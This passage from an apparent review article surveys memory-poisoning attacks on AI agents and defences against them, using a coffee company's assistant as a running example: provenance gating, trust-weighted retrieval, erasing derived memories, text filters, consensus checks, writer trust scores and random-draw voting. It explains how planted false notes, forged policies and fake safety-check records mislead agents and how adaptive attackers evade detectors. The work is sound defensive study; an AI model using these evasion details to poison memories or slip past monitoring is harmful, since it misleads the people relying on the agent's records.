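The protection lasts only while every link in the chain stays above the threshold. Suppose a language model gives the first link a weight of 0.9 and each later link 30 per cent less than the one before. The fifth link then has a weight of $0.9\times0.7^4\approx0.22$. With a threshold of 0.3, the outside label survives four rewrites and disappears at the fifth. An entry with no strong parent counts as fully trusted, so the article's account number would then be trusted as much as the company's own records. A higher threshold would remove the label sooner.

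An agent can also fail to record any parent for an entry, and the attack then succeeds. Ouyang and Hou offer a strict setting that refuses sensitive actions based on entries without parents. This setting stops the attack, but it also blocks a reminder that the user wrote directly, because that entry has no parents.

The main tests of MemLineage gave every entry in the agent's context a weight of 1 so that links would not fade. MemLineage stopped all three scripted attacks, while signatures alone stopped one. Because the script fixed both the attack and the agent's behaviour, these tests check only that the mechanism works as designed. The evidence from live models is limited. GPT-5.3-Codex performed the attacker's action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage, but zero in 20 is still compatible with a true rate of up to 16 per cent.

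In Louck's version, derivation links disappear when the agent summarises. They can also disappear when a language model judges the weights, but they would not if every entry in the context counted as a parent. Louck's 47 per cent for derivation links should therefore not be read as MemLineage's failure rate in this setting.

But counting everything attaches the outside label to a lot of material. If Priya had the fraudster's article and a genuine bill open in the same session, a gate that reacted to any untrusted text would refuse to pay the bill. Ouyang and Hou therefore also check where each value in an action came from. In 13 scripted cases that mixed trusted and untrusted material, this check blocked all the attacker's values and still let nine of the actions go through, while the cruder gate let none through. In some of those nine, the check substituted the correct value from a trusted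 record.

### Ranking untrusted entries lower

A gate on actions doesn't determine how to treat untrusted entries when the agent is only answering questions. One option is to rank them lower in searches. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested this on their own product, the open-source memory system Aegis.

The experiment used 120 questions about long chat histories and added three short false conversations for each, or about 1.2 per cent of the store. These conversations gave wrong answers in wording similar to the questions and contained no hidden commands. The agent's accuracy fell from 85 to 30 per cent.

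Aegis ranks entries by a weighted sum, mainly of similarity to the question, with weight $w_s$, and trust in the channel, with weight $w_t$. Trust is 0 for outside content and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. If two entries are otherwise equal, the untrusted one ranks higher when its lead in similarity exceeds

$$\frac{0.7\,w_t}{w_s}.$$

With the product's default weights, this margin was 0.175. The false conversations led by 0.32, so the default penalty made practically no difference. Karunanidhi then raised the margin to 0.544 and tried it on three versions of the store.

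| What the store contained | Correct answers, no penalty | Correct answers, heavier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Poison as the only untrusted content | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| Poison and harmless untrusted content | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| No poison, but true answers labelled untrusted | 85.8% | 4.2% |

The 70 per cent figure makes the method look better than it is, because none of the harmless untrusted content was needed to answer the questions, and removing it also removed distractions. In the last version, the penalty pushed every true answer out of the search results, but the agent rarely made up an answer and declined to answer in 96 per cent of cases.

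That version is extreme, but the coffee company would come close to it on some subjects. Nearly everything it knows about delivery access comes from customers, so a heavy penalty on customers' notes would hide the café owner's true note along with Tom's false one.

Karunanidhi concludes that no single weight works, and proposes limiting how many places in the results untrusted entries can take. Nobody has tested this in Aegis. If the assistant limited customers' notes to two of the five places, an attacker could no longer fill all five. But an attacker who words false notes to match likely questions would often take both of those places, keeping out other customers' true notes.

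### Removing a bad entry's descendants

When someone discovers that account 4417 belongs to a fraudster, deleting the team policy is not enough. Priya's note could produce the same policy again the next night, and other entries may already depend on it.

Lin and colleagues describe a study of agents that learn new skills from old ones. Deleting the harmful skills restored little of the lost performance. Also deleting every skill descended from them restored more, but not all of it. The researchers already knew which skills were descendants, whereas a company would have to work that out from its records.

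*MEMOREPAIR* (2026) withdraws every affected entry from service before preparing corrected versions, then republishes those that pass a check. Correcting entries one at a time would leave the uncorrected ones available, and the agent might use them to write new entries.

How much a company has to withdraw depends on how the agent writes its memories. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, measured this with LinEra, a system they designed for people who want their data erased. When the agent writes a memory, LinEra records everything the agent could see at the time as a parent of that memory. It encrypts each entry with a key that depends on its parents' keys, so destroying one key makes all the descendants unreadable without anyone having to find them.

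In the experiment, a language model wrote memories of ten long conversations and then had to forget a random 1 per cent of the messages. Answer quality here is a score from 0 to 100 for how closely an answer's wording matches that of the correct answer.

| How the agent wrote memories | Derived memories erased | Answer quality before | After erasure | After rewriting lost memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
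| Summaries of whole sessions | 73.0% | 27.8 | 13.8 | 27.9 |
| Facts from four messages at a time | 3.8% | 31.8 | 30.7 | 31.8 |

A memory that depends on $f$ messages survives only if the system forgets none of them. If it forgets a random share $p$ of all messages, the chance of survival is about $(1-p)^f$. With $p=0.01$, a memory that depends on four messages has a 96 per cent chance of surviving, while one that depends on 100 messages has only a 37 per cent chance. Whole-session summaries depended on an average of 182 messages, because the model also read older summaries when it wrote new ones.

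After an attack, a company would remove a few particular sources, not a random 1 per cent. In an earlier run with a smaller model that summarised whole sessions, forgetting one message erased an average of 58 of the 967 derived memories, and 234 in the worst case. An early message tends to have more memories derived from it than a late one, so discovering an attack quickly saves a lot of repair. A poisoned entry might lead to more derived memories than an average message, since an attacker words it to come up often in searches.

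Small windows also have the drawback that the model copies more secrets into derived memories. Ameur and colleagues planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in the conversations. The model copied 60 of them exactly when it summarised whole sessions, and 68 when it worked from four messages. A planted account number would probably also survive more often with small windows. A company that uses them may therefore have more poison to remove, but lose fewer good memories when removing it.

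Recording fewer parents for each memory reduces how much is erased, but it can leave traces of what was meant to be forgotten. When LinEra recorded only the three items most similar to each new memory, forgetting 35 planted messages erased 56 entries and messages instead of 526. However, what remained still revealed the subject of three of the secrets. After a poisoning attack, similar leftovers would be false entries that people believed had been erased.

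Erasing poisoned entries is a poor response, because investigators need to read them to work out what the attacker wanted. Hiding them from searches would stop the harm and preserve the evidence.

A company without derivation records can instead restore the whole memory from a copy made before the attack. This also discards every honest note written since, which might mean losing weeks of work if the fraud went unnoticed that long. Lin and colleagues add that the restored memory must respect later deletions and changes in access. If the café owner closed her account last week and asked the company to forget her, restoring last month's copy must not bring back her details.

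Some systems trace links from memories to actions and redo only the affected steps. In one case that Lin and colleagues cite, this made recovery faster and cheaper, but some faults came back. Repairing the memory can't recover money that has already reached the fraudster's account, but the finance team can use the links to find which payments relied on the false policy and contact the bank about each one.

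### Accurate records of false claims

A provenance record can be accurate even when the claim is false. If Tom falsely tells the assistant that the grinder has been discontinued, the record still correctly names his account, the time and the conversation. Karunanidhi makes the same point about trust labels, which describe the channel that content came through, not whether the content is true.

Recording where a memory came from doesn't stop an attacker who pays someone with a good account. A competitor could pay a long-standing customer to report that the grinders keep breaking down, and the assistant would sign and store the note, correctly recording that it came from a real buyer. A hijacked account produces equally convincing records. Ouyang and Hou assume that attackers cannot steal the signing keys, and Louck assumes that each channel really belongs to its claimed owner. Louck's rule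 of two confirmations limits the actions that one hijacked source can cause, but it doesn't stop the agent from treating that source's false claims as true.

The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found work without a hijacked account. When a visitor clicks one, a system that judges by channel would record the visitor as the source and give full authority to the request from the company behind the button, unless the assistant distinguished text filled in by a link from text the user typed.

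A verified-purchase label, like a signature, doesn't show that what someone wrote is true. The paid Amazon reviewers would have qualified for the label, and so would a competitor who bought a bag of beans.

Good records become more useful once somebody doubts a memory. They let the company see that three notes about the grinder all came from one article and count them as a single report. Priya could see that a warning came from a customer, even if the assistant withheld the customer's name. If Tom's note proves false, the company can withdraw whatever the assistant wrote based on it and check everything else from his account against the supplier's records.

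## Detecting and down-weighting suspect memories

A company needs a reason to suspect a memory before it can trace it. Software can screen text before the agent saves it, compare an entry with related ones when the agent retrieves it, or score each writer's behaviour over time. A fourth approach limits how much a small number of entries can change an answer, without trying to identify which entries are false.

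### Screening text before the agent saves it

Many companies already use filters against prompt injection, and poisoned text often arrives by the same routes, so Dash and colleagues tested four of these filters on attacks from MPBench. One of them, PromptArmor, uses a 70-billion-parameter language model to judge the text. They also retrained or adapted three of the filters for memory poisoning.

Each arrow in this table goes from the original filter to the adapted one. The explicit attacks contain commands or obvious repetition, while the plausible-looking ones read like ordinary facts, records or procedures.

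| Filter | All attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged | Explicit attacks caught | Plausible-looking attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 67.67% → 61.6% | 1.0% → 2.67% | 84.44% → 74.45% | 42.50% → 42.34% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% → 61.0% | 45.0% → 8.67% | 68.33% → 72.78% | 28.34% → 43.33% |
| PIGuard | 38.33% → 47.67% | 0.33% → 5.33% | 51.67% → 48.33% | 18.34% → 46.66% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |

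PromptArmor did best, while DataFilter flagged harmless texts more than twice as often as attacks. Retraining helped CommandSans most, by cutting its false alarms. After retraining, PIGuard caught nine more attacks in every hundred but raised 16 times as many false alarms, and PromptArmor got slightly worse on both counts. No version of any filter caught half of the plausible-looking attacks. Dash and colleagues think this weakness is structural, because a false statement that a supplier has discontinued a grinder can look exactly like a true one.

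Filters that inspect memory entries have similar trouble. In tests of the attack *MemMorph* (2026), a language model that audited entries lowered the attack's success rate by 23.7 percentage points, more than two simpler filters did, but the attack still succeeded on over half the tasks. The anomaly detector *MEMSAD* (2026) caught 40 per cent of MINJA's entries and 20 per cent of InjecMEM's. Its scores distinguished MINJA's entries from honest ones better than the 40 per cent suggests, since a MINJA entry scored as more suspicious than an honest one about 91 per cent of the time. A lower threshold would catch more MINJA entries but also flag more honest ones.

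A filter can fail completely on text that looks official. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) wrote false company policies that led agents to put forbidden customer identifiers in their reports. A classifier trained on memory poisoning flagged nothing in 508 checks, though it caught all ten entries written in the style of MINJA and AgentPoison. This result overstates the classifier's weakness, because the researchers designed their policies to pass such filters. But a real attacker could also test a policy against a filter before uploading it.

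Filtering a memory after it has been summarized may be too late, because the summary can hide what was suspicious about the original. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, studied this with hostile language, which is easier to measure than falsehood. They simulated 200 pairs of online discussions in which one participant was either hostile or constructive, and a language model kept a running summary for those who joined later. A standard toxicity classifier passed every summary. Even so, later messages in the hostile discussions had an average toxicity of 0.141 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.001 in the others.

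Rewriting the finished summaries left a gap of 0.086. Removing or rewriting hostile messages before the model summarised them left a gap of less than 0.001. Early filtering had an extra advantage in this test because it also cleaned up the message that the next participant read directly. But when participants read only the summary, the gap was still 0.097, so the summaries themselves carried some of the hostility. The coffee company's filter should therefore check the supplier's brochure as well as the assistant's note about it, though this helps only if the brochure contains something the filter can recognise.

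### Fifteen false alerts for each true one

Suppose that one in every 1,000 new memory entries is poisoned, and that PromptArmor does as well on them as it did on MPBench. Poisoned entries are so rare that even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate produces far more false alerts than true ones:

$$\frac{\text{false alerts}}{\text{true alerts}}=\frac{0.999\times0.01}{0.001\times0.6767}\approx 15.$$

If the coffee company blocked every flagged entry, it would lose about 15 honest notes for each poisoned one it stopped. It could have an employee check the alerts instead. With 200 new notes a day, the employee would see about two false alerts a day and a true one about once a week, while a poisoned note would still get through roughly every fortnight. The workload is manageable, but staying alert is harder, since someone who has seen 15 false alarms in a row may approve the next note without ringing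 the supplier.

The ratio of false to true alerts depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. If one entry in 100 were poisoned, there would be only one or two false alerts for each true one. If attackers used only plausible-looking text, PromptArmor would catch fewer poisoned entries and the ratio would rise to about 24. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. The published percentages fit a test with about 300 harmless texts, in which 1 per cent would be just three false alarms. If so, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.3 to 2.9 per cent, which would mean 5 to 43 false alerts for each true one.

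The same calculation shows why a filter's catch rate is a poor guide on its own. The retrained PIGuard catches more attacks than the original, but it would raise about 112 false alerts for each true one, compared with about nine for the original.

### Comparing an entry with related ones

A memory that looks harmless by itself may stand out next to others on the same subject. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) bases a defence on this. When a request arrives, the system retrieves several related memories and has the language model reason about the request separately with each one. It reduces each line of reasoning to a short chain of linked facts and drops any memory whose chain differs too much from the rest.

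Suppose a salesperson asks for a quote for the grinder and the assistant retrieves four notes. Three lead it to quote for the grinder, and one leads it to quote for a rival's model. The check drops the outlying note and saves the reasoning it led to as a "lesson". Before acting, the assistant compares its plan with its stored lessons and reconsiders if the plan resembles an earlier mistake.

Wei and colleagues tested their defence, A-MemGuard, on a medical agent running on GPT-4o-mini. Without a defence, the AgentPoison attack succeeded every time. A-MemGuard cut its success rate to about 2 per cent at the retrieval stage, but only to 36 per cent from start to finish. Their headline claim of a reduction of over 95 per cent fits only the retrieval figure. Against another attack, MINJA, on multiple-choice questions, the defence cut the success rate from 67 to 26 per cent. The medical agent's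 accuracy on ordinary requests fell from 83 to 71 per cent, although a question-answering agent became more accurate.

In a test with a Llama model, retrieving eight memories instead of four cut the attack's success rate from 36 to 4 per cent. Sunil and colleagues had found that retrieving more memories helped the attacker. Both results make sense, because retrieving more memories helps whichever side has more of the relevant memories in the store. A-MemGuard's design assumes that the honest side has more.

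Other researchers have had mixed results with the defence. *MAFIA* (2026) tested the defence's official code with GPT-5.4-mini on nine pairs of patients. The code flagged 72 to 81 per cent of the poisoned entries that the agent retrieved, but also 41 to 48 per cent of the honest ones. Ahad and colleagues found that the defence also blocked eight out of ten genuine regulatory documents and missed half of their false policies, though ten documents are too few for a precise rate.

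In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) planted records in which a medical agent appeared to have already completed its safety checks. The records supported one another and became the majority. All 50 attempts succeeded, with or without the A-MemGuard defence. Against a shopping agent, which could also see competing evidence in the product listings, A-MemGuard lowered the attack's success rate from 48 to 38 per cent.

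The best result came from a simplified version of A-MemGuard that Sharma (2026) used for comparison in *SMSR*. With one false entry added to 20 honest ones, the attack succeeded in 3.8 per cent of 450 trials. This version compares the agent's answer using its memory with the model's answer without it, and uses the second if they differ. The questions were about an invented company's rules, which the model could not know without the memory. The check would therefore tend to reject true memories as well, so the attack may have failed partly because the agent was ignoring its memory.

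### When the false entries are the majority

A consensus check relies on the majority of the entries retrieved for one question, so it fails much as Cairn's scores did once false reports became as numerous as honest ones. If there is only one honest note about deliveries to a café, two false notes that agree can outvote it, and A-MemGuard would then save the honest reasoning as a mistake to avoid.

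A true entry can also disagree with the others. If the supplier discontinues the grinder, the first note recording this will contradict every older note about it. And if the café owner is the only person who has mentioned her street, the assistant has nothing to compare her note with. Lin and colleagues point out that a defence like A-MemGuard depends on useful memories already in the store and on evidence from outside it. For the grinder, that evidence could be the supplier's current price list.

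Ahad and colleagues suggest looking at which searches return an entry instead of at its content. Their false policies had to influence three agents with different jobs, so searches on very different subjects returned them. In the tests, no genuine document appeared for more than one kind of search, and the measure separated the two groups perfectly. In a company's memory the groups would probably overlap. Many searches would return a true note that all quotes must exclude tax, while few would return a false note about one café.

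They also describe a way to find the entry causing harm. The company removes entries one at a time, starting with those retrieved most often, and reruns the task until the harm stops. This found the false policy in 21 of 24 usable cases and flagged no entry in 14 harmless cases. However, someone has to notice the harm first, and if either of two false notes is enough to mislead the assistant, removing one doesn't stop the harm.

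### Scoring the writer

A memory system can also judge entries by the record of whoever wrote them. Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, describes a memory that several AI agents share on one person's computer. Each agent has a trust score $t$, which starts at 1. After each good or bad act, the system updates it:

$$t_{\text{new}}=t+\frac{\delta}{1+0.01\,n},$$

where $n$ is the number of acts the system has already counted for that agent. The value of $\delta$ is 0.01 for a write that is consistent with the memory and −0.02 for one that contradicts it. Content flagged as harmful costs 0.03. An agent whose score drops below 0.3 can no longer write or delete entries.

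The denominator makes each act count for less as the agent's history grows, which keeps the score stable but also protects an attacker who waits. Trust has to fall by 0.7 before the system blocks an agent. If 1 is the maximum score, an agent with $n$ good acts behind it can make about

$$k\approx(100+n)\,(e^{0.35}-1)\approx0.42\,(100+n)$$

contradictory writes in a row before that happens.

| Good acts before the attack | Contradictory writes before the block |
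|---|---|
| 0 | 42 |
| 100 | 84 |
| 1,000 | 461 |
| 10,000 | about 4,230 |

An attacker can behave well for any length of time first, and every 100 good acts allow about 42 more bad ones. Even an attacker that starts misbehaving immediately gets 42 bad acts, because new agents start fully trusted. Starting with full trust is the opposite of Friedman and Resnick's dues, and of the influence limiter, which starts every rater with close to zero influence. It is less risky on one person's computer, where the owner chooses which agents to install, than it would be for the coffee company, where ten new customer accounts could make 420 contradictory writes between them.

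The count also depends on the system noticing every bad write. If the memory has no other entry on the subject, a false note contradicts nothing and might even earn its writer some trust.

Bhardwaj's tests used a different formula, under which agents start at 0.667 and raise their score only by behaving well. After 200 acts each, honest agents averaged about 0.95 and an agent that had always behaved badly scored 0.05. A "sleeper" that behaved well for 100 acts and badly for the next 100 ended at 0.25, below the threshold. The test program had correct information about which acts were bad, so these results show how the score responds to such information. They don't show how well the system recognises a false entry, or test the rule that the paper presents as its own.

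Blocking an agent stops new entries, but those it has already written stay in memory unless someone removes them. The score also doesn't reduce an agent's influence before it is blocked, so an agent with a score of 0.31 can write as freely as one with a perfect score, and its entries rank no lower in searches. Bhardwaj suggests factoring trust into the ranking, but this would face the same difficulty as Karunanidhi's penalties on untrusted sources.

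Deshmukh and Das, in *MemShield*, look for groups of writers instead of scoring each writer separately. Their defence checks the metadata of entries (details about how they were written) for signs that several accounts or sources are working together. Tracing reviewers on a blockchain to a common source of money works on the same principle. The approach fails if the attackers share nothing that the company records.

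### Limiting what a few entries can do

Sharma's defence, SMSR, accepts that some false entries will get through. Its first part admits only entries that the system has signed, which stops an intruder with a database password but not a customer who lies to the assistant. The second part deals with the customer. It works in four steps:

1. The agent retrieves the 20 signed entries closest to the question.
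2. It draws five of them at random and answers the question using only those.
3. It repeats the draw four more times, which gives five answers.
4. A language model labels each answer "correct", "malicious" or "neither", and the agent gives an answer that has the most common label.

If one of the 20 entries is false, each draw includes it with a probability of 5/20, or one in four. The false answer needs at least three of the five votes. Even if the model repeats the falsehood every time it sees it, the probability of that is

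$$\binom53(0.25)^3(0.75)^2+\binom54(0.25)^4(0.75)+(0.25)^5\approx0.104.$$

The attack can therefore succeed at most 10.4 per cent of the time. The limit rises to 40.2 per cent if two of the 20 entries are false, and to 68.4 per cent if three are. To keep the limit at 10 per cent or less, the agent would have to retrieve 39 entries if two were false and 57 if three were.

Sharma tested the method on 15 questions about an invented company's policies. With 20 honest entries and one false one, the attack succeeded in 8 per cent of 450 trials. With only ten honest entries, it succeeded 37.8 per cent of the time with one false entry and 92.7 per cent with three, close to the calculated limits of 41.5 and 94.5 per cent. In another test, an attacker with only ordinary chat access led the agent to write the false entry itself. SMSR reduced that attack's success rate from 65.3 to 5.3 per cent.

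The guarantee applies only if every write passes through the signing system, the attacker doesn't have the key, and there is a limit on how many false entries can reach the 20. Sharma suggests limiting how much each user can write and rejecting near-duplicates, but fake accounts would get around a per-user limit. The proof also assumes that a false answer needs at least three votes to win. With three possible labels, two votes can tie for first place, so the system needs a safe rule for ties.

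The most doubtful assumption is that the judge can identify malicious answers. To do that, it needs some information about the right answer, and a company with such a judge could reject malicious answers without a vote. A vote on exact wording doesn't need that information, but in one run of the 15 questions it let the false answer win 93.3 per cent of the time, compared with 13.3 per cent when the system counted labels. The false answers all gave the same figure, while the honest ones split the vote, many of them saying in different ways that the agent didn't know. A judge that only grouped answers making the same claim might be enough, but the guarantee would then depend on how accurately it grouped them.

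The method also limits a lone true entry as tightly as a lone false one. If only the café owner's note mentions when her street closes, it appears in a quarter of the draws on average and has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in at least three. In Sharma's test, the share of ordinary questions the agent answered correctly fell only from 90 to 85 per cent. But the main test store held ten honest entries, so a draw of five included half of them. The method works much better for subjects many people have written about, such as a popular machine's reliability, than for one café's delivery hours. It also takes ten calls to a language model per question instead of one.

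### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these tests use attacks that were not designed to get past the defence. Karamchandani and colleagues show how much this can matter with SENTINEL, a detector they built to catch their own forged records. It scores each record on five signs of forgery, such as claims of a perfect history. It reduced the attack's success against the medical agent from 100 per cent to none in 50 trials, and flagged none of 326 honest records.

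However, the researchers built the detector's list of suspicious phrases by studying the templates that the attack used. When they tested the detector against an attacker who knew its rules, its main component no longer provided significant protection. Similarly, fake profiles in recommender systems had passed a test that their makers knew about.

Sharma argues that any fixed filter that looks only at an entry's text and the question will let through some fluent, relevant text that makes a false claim. The proof covers filters that accept such text, so it doesn't apply to a filter that rejects almost everything or one that checks claims against a supplier's records. The proof rules out a guarantee of stopping every attack, but a filter that stops two-thirds of them is still useful if most attackers are companies copying ready-made text, as in the emails Microsoft studied.

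SMSR's random draws are less exposed to this problem because an attacker who knows the method still can't choose which five entries the agent draws. The attacker's best options are to plant more entries or to deceive the judge, and the company can make planting harder by controlling who may open an account. Ahad and colleagues make a similar argument for their measure of how widely searches return an entry. They altered their false policies in 25 ways, and no version escaped the measure while remaining fully effective. They acknowledge that this result covers only attacks that use a single entry, not several entries working together.

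No known defence works against every kind of poisoning. In *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested several defences, including an adapted version of A-MemGuard, as part of a benchmark with six recent language models. The protection was incomplete and varied with the type of attack.

Some of Pan and colleagues' attacks left no false entry to detect. One type changed which experiences the agent kept from the same pool of true ones, and another changed only the order in which it processed them. Both could lead to bad decisions later. At the coffee company, the assistant might have 100 true notes about a grinder and room for ten. If it kept only complaints, every note would pass an accuracy check, but the sales team would get a false impression of the machine. The researchers set the selection and the order themselves, so their results show the effects of such interference but not how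 easily an outsider could cause it.
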